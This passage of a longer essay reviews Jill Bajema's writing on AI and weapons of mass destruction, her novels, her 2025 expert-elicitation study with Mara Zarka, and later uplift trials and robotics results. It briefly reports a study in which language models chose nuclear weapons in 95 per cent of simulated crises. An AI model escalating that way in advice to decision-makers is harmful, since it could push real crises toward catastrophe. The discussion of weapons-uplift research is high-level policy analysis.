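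In the first Kingsley book, *Bionic Bug* (Bajema, 2018), Kingsley investigates a friend's death and comes across remote-controlled beetles, gene editing and a plan to release a biological weapon in Washington. The plot closely resembles the stadium attack in *WMD in the Digital Age*, published the same year, but the novel's villain is more believable because he is a rogue scientist who could already have the practical skill he needs. In the second book, *Project Gecko* (Bajema, 2018), Chinese operatives try to steal defense technology, and Kingsley gets help from an AI virtual assistant.

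*Rescind Order* is the novel closest to the nuclear project. CNS describes it as a technothriller about "future AI risks for nuclear war". It was out by May 2021, when the project was still getting started and before most of the European Leadership Network's reports. The title suggests the lesson that any mistake AI introduces has to be found before launch, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight. A general reader is much more likely to learn that from a thriller than from a workshop report.

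Writing fiction can expose a gap in a seemingly complete plan that a risk assessment might miss, because a novelist has to decide who is in the room, what they know and how long they have. Common Dreams' *We Can't Prevent Future Nuclear Wars Unless We Imagine Them Today* (2021) similarly argues for imagining several futures without trying to predict one. Its example is Singapore, whose government has practiced foresight for more than 40 years. But Singapore has done well for many reasons, so the example can't show how much foresight contributed.

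Readers can't tell from a story how likely its events are. If a plot needs six things to go wrong, and each has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has less than a 2 per cent chance. Yet each added detail tends to make the sequence feel more likely, because it makes the story more vivid. Thrillers also leave out uneventful cases. A novel in which the software correctly identifies a false alarm and nothing else happens would be hard to sell, so a reader who learned about AI only from thrillers would never come across the main argument for using it in a warning system. A novelist also controls every character, whereas the players in the tabletop exercise were free to ignore the machine's advice. They trusted it less than a novelist writing about blind faith in AI would probably have assumed.

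## What does she now say about AI and weapons of mass destruction?

At the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), Bajema has written about AI mainly for diplomats and officials, and she co-edited the *Nonproliferation Review*. Whether she still works there is unclear. Her CNS biography calls her a Senior Research Associate and co-editor of the journal. *Revolution or Evolution?*, a January 2026 notice about her latest study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), also calls her a Senior Research Associate. But by August 2026 her name was gone from *Experts*, the CNS staff list. An older, undated version of the list includes her twice, as a staff member and as a non-resident fellow.

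The newer list has 37 staff members, down from 53, and also omits her co-editor, Daniel Horner. In November she was missing from the center's *Experts by Location* too, but that is weaker evidence that she left, because the list seems to have lacked her name as early as October 2025. She has probably left the center, but none of the lists gives a date or a reason.

CNS is part of the Middlebury Institute, which is closing and where Bajema took her master's degree. Middlebury's trustees voted in August 2025 to end all in-person programs there, and the last online degrees will finish in August 2027. Middlebury says that CNS will continue, with offices in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna. It also says that Soka University of America has agreed to buy the Monterey campus and run some graduate programs there.

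In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts to the Asilomar conference grounds in California to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. It then published a set of principles, and its journal devoted a special issue to AI and WMD, according to the center's *AI* page.

### A primer for diplomats

In *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, Bajema (2024) asked diplomats and policymakers to learn how AI works before deciding how much to fear it. The primer came out in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT. In her view, many specialists in her field were wrong to argue that a digital technology would hardly affect the physical work of making weapons, especially nuclear ones, and then worried too much about chatbots after ChatGPT came out.

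She thought both mistakes came from treating AI as a single new thing. Computers and weapons programs had "practically grown up together" since the 1950s. She therefore wanted officials to find out where weapons programs already used computers, which steps were automated, and where there was enough data to train a model.

Bajema's main distinction is between predictive and generative AI. A predictive model, the kind she had in mind in 2018, does one defined task, such as sorting shipping records into normal and suspicious. If the question changes, its developers have to start again with new data. A generative model learns from a very broad collection of material and produces new text, images or designs. It can handle almost any subject, but its answers involve some randomness, and some are convincing but false. She gives the example of an AI-written crisis exercise whose technical details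 turn out, halfway through, to be wrong.

The distinction matters for proliferation because a good predictive model for weapons work needs rare data and specialists, which favors governments, while anyone can use a chatbot. Bajema cautioned that the division is a teaching device, since all of these models make predictions in the technical sense.

Parts of the primer are now out of date. She left open whether AI progress would stall, and it didn't. She discussed US regulation under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked the following month. The two categories are also less distinct now, because a generative model working as an agent can operate a specialized predictive tool for someone who couldn't have used it alone. The need for expertise once limited such tools to a few people, but it is now a weaker safeguard.

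She published one other piece that month, on a subject closer to her older work. In *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth*, a *Foreign Policy* article dated 16 December, Bajema (2024) asked whether AUKUS, the submarine agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States, makes sense if the oceans are becoming easier to see into.

### A year of asking experts

Bajema gave her fullest answer on AI and WMD in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a September 2025 paper with Mara Zarka of VCDNP. The paper reports on a year-long study of how AI might affect the making of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that works against WMD, funded the study.

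There are almost no known cases of anyone using AI to make such a weapon, so they had little direct evidence to study. They used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments where data are scarce. They drew on a literature review and preliminary interviews to write a survey of about 150 questions. Respondents answered only the parts they knew about, partly on numerical scales and partly in their own words. A workshop of people from government, universities and industry then discussed the results and imagined how things might develop.

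The core questions drew 20 to 42 answers each on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons, and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

The study is based on the idea that today's AI can help with a step in making a weapon only if somebody has first turned that step into data or into a process that a machine can run. Bajema described this change as digitization in 2018, and here she uses it to judge where AI can help. A genome easily meets the condition because it is already a file, but the skill of keeping a delicate laboratory process going mostly doesn't.

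The test is slightly out of date. Models now also learn by trial and error against an automatic check, as they do in mathematics and programming, so a missing dataset is less of an obstacle. But nobody has an automatic check for whether a weapon would work, and the argument still holds for the later stages.

### Three reasons for doubt

Bajema and Zarka first ask what problem AI would solve for somebody who wants a weapon. Governments worked out many of the technical steps decades ago, and for many traditional chemical agents the existing methods are already effective. The obstacle is often nontechnical, such as a lack of material, a building or people willing to work there. They expect a rational weapons-maker to compare AI with the older methods and sometimes decide against using it, particularly because a custom model needs computing power, curated data and a second set of experts.

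This argument is persuasive for a government deciding whether to build its own system, but weaker for an individual with a subscription, who has no significant investment decision to make. That person can ask a question, ignore the answer if it looks useless, and ask another.

Their second argument is that capability does not imply intent. They distinguish "uplift", the ability AI could add for people with little skill, from "raising the ceiling", what it could add for experts. They complain that writers on AI and biology discuss both at length but say much less about who would want to use the result. Information about biological weapons has become easier to get over the past three decades, yet few non-state groups have gone from interest to action. The experts they interviewed also thought that risk analysts overestimate how inventive attackers are. Most attackers stay with methods they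 know, and conventional weapons are easier to get and control.

History supports their view, but intent and capability aren't independent. Some people never form a serious intention because the project looks hopeless, and they might reconsider if it looked feasible. Even if intent stays just as rare, a larger pool of capable people is more likely to include someone who has it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one capable person in a million would want to use such a weapon. Among 100,000 capable people, the chance that at least one wants to is about 10 per cent. Among a million, it is about 63 per cent.

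The third argument is based on the five stages a weapons program must complete: research, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery. Bajema and Zarka find that AI helps most with computer work, much of it early in the process. For nuclear weapons, AI can improve a simulation but can't supply the uranium or plutonium. For biological weapons, it can speed up research, but living things behave unpredictably, and there is little data on weaponization because that stage has few civilian uses. For chemical weapons, the later work still requires experienced people and carries a high risk of accident or discovery.

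This argument relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Jonathan Tucker had stressed in 2011. The authors accept that AI can record some of what experts know and suggest what to try when an experiment fails, but they don't think it can replace dexterity or the judgment that comes from long practice. Several of the people they interviewed said more bluntly that anyone who needs a chatbot to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

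Early help can raise the risk even though, as the argument shows, it doesn't guarantee a weapon. If, again with invented numbers, a group has a 20 per cent chance of getting through the research stage and a 10 per cent chance at each of three later ones, its overall chance is 1 in 5,000. If AI raises only the first figure, to 80 per cent, the overall chance quadruples, though it is still tiny. Early help makes almost no difference only when a later barrier is close to absolute, as fissile material is for a small group.

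### An accelerator, but for whom?

The survey's main finding is that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Respondents broadly agreed that it does more to speed up people who already have skill and money than to help beginners catch up. They expected the largest near-term effects to be in planning and disinformation, with smaller effects in making weapons. For example, a false report of a chemical attack could cause panic and hinder the emergency services without requiring any chemicals.

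The slogan leaves out people with some scientific training, who should probably worry governments most. In their detailed results, Bajema and Zarka report that for biological weapons, AI most helps state programs and "mid-level" people, meaning scientists who lack only the knowledge of how to turn their work into a weapon. For chemical weapons, it most helps people with some background in chemistry. There are far more people with science degrees than there are state weapons programs. If AI can bring a competent biologist up to the level of a weapons specialist, it matters less that it doesn't do the same for a complete novice.

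The appendix is also more alarming than the main text in places. According to the main text, AI "hits its limits" at the physical stages. According to the appendix, AI may lower technical barriers "across the entire biological weapons pathway". The two passages differ partly because the first describes the present and the second describes what may come. Still, an official who read only the first 23 pages would be less alarmed than one who read all 40.

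Bajema and Zarka also argue that the focus on biology has drawn attention away from nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states are already testing or using AI in early warning and targeting. The danger here is that a government with nuclear weapons will misread a crisis, which could happen without terrorists learning anything new. Bajema had worked on this problem at CSR.

The nuclear side has had more attention since. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, held a roundtable for AI and nuclear specialists, which the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes. The same month, newspapers reported a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans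 Might* (2026) accepts that result but argues that the fear of a machine launching the missiles has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. That is close to Bajema and Zarka's position, since the systems they describe advise people rather than replace them.

Their eight recommendations are mostly cautious. They want AI training for diplomats, more contact between industry and government, and export controls and nuclear inspections that take account of AI. They also want inspectors to use AI and researchers to build tools that can spot suspicious purchases or fake reports. They propose international norms that keep nuclear forces under meaningful human control. Better public health systems are perhaps the safest investment on the list, because they help against any outbreak, whatever its cause.

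Of the paper's recommendations, the most important for its own credibility is to keep testing how much a wide range of models can help someone make weapons. Without such tests, nobody could tell when the term "evolution" no longer applied.

### How strong is the evidence?

The samples are small. If 17 people chosen at random split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points either way, and with 53 people it would be about 13. The respondents weren't chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger and harder to estimate. The authors mostly write that "most" respondents agreed or that there was "strong consensus", without giving percentages, so a reader can't tell a vote of 11 to 9 from one of 19 to 1.

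Bajema and Zarka gave priority to experts who advise or support government decision-makers. They had good reason to, because such experts may know things about real weapons programs that outsiders don't. But these experts may also share assumptions, and they may know how hard weapons are to make without knowing how fast AI is improving. The study measures what a well-placed group of experts believed in 2024 and 2025, without testing whether they were right.

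Others have tried to test it. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic (2025) described a trial in which people planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute (2025) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models had become better than PhD-level experts at giving advice on failed experiments.

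Bajema and Zarka's paper offers an answer to most of this, which is that a plan still has to be turned into a weapon, and that people can score well on a written test without being able to do the work. The best controlled study so far supports them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group completed the core series of tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

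So "not an equaliser" looks about right for novices using the models of mid-2025. The British result fits the paper less well. Much of what beginners used to need from an experienced colleague was advice on why an experiment failed, and it seems that more of this knowledge can be written down than the experts assumed. Nobody has run a comparable trial on the mid-level scientists identified in the survey. The models in the Hong trial are also now more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

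### What would change the verdict

The authors name three developments that would overturn their conclusion. The first is AI joined to capable robots, perhaps humanoid, that could do the hands-on work. The second is a model that masters the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology. The third is AI that matches or exceeds human knowledge in every field and begins to advance science by itself, which would reduce the tacit knowledge a weapons-maker needs.

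Robots have improved but are still much less capable than a skilled technician. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, but that job is repetitive and the workplace was arranged for it. When Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid, the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That failure rate would be dangerous around toxic material. A weapons-maker wouldn't need a humanoid, though. The paper itself lists automated equipment and "cloud" laboratories, which customers operate remotely, as already lowering some barriers.

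AI's ability to advance science has grown much further and faster than the paper's cautious wording suggested, most of all in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the field's 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a year. But mathematics involves the least laboratory work of any science, so this progress is little evidence of whether a model has mastered biology or chemistry, where ideas have to hold up in experiments.

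A survey of working scientists fits the third argument well. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. They conclude that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking. A secret weapons program would face the same bottleneck with fewer people, worse equipment and no safe way to get outside help.
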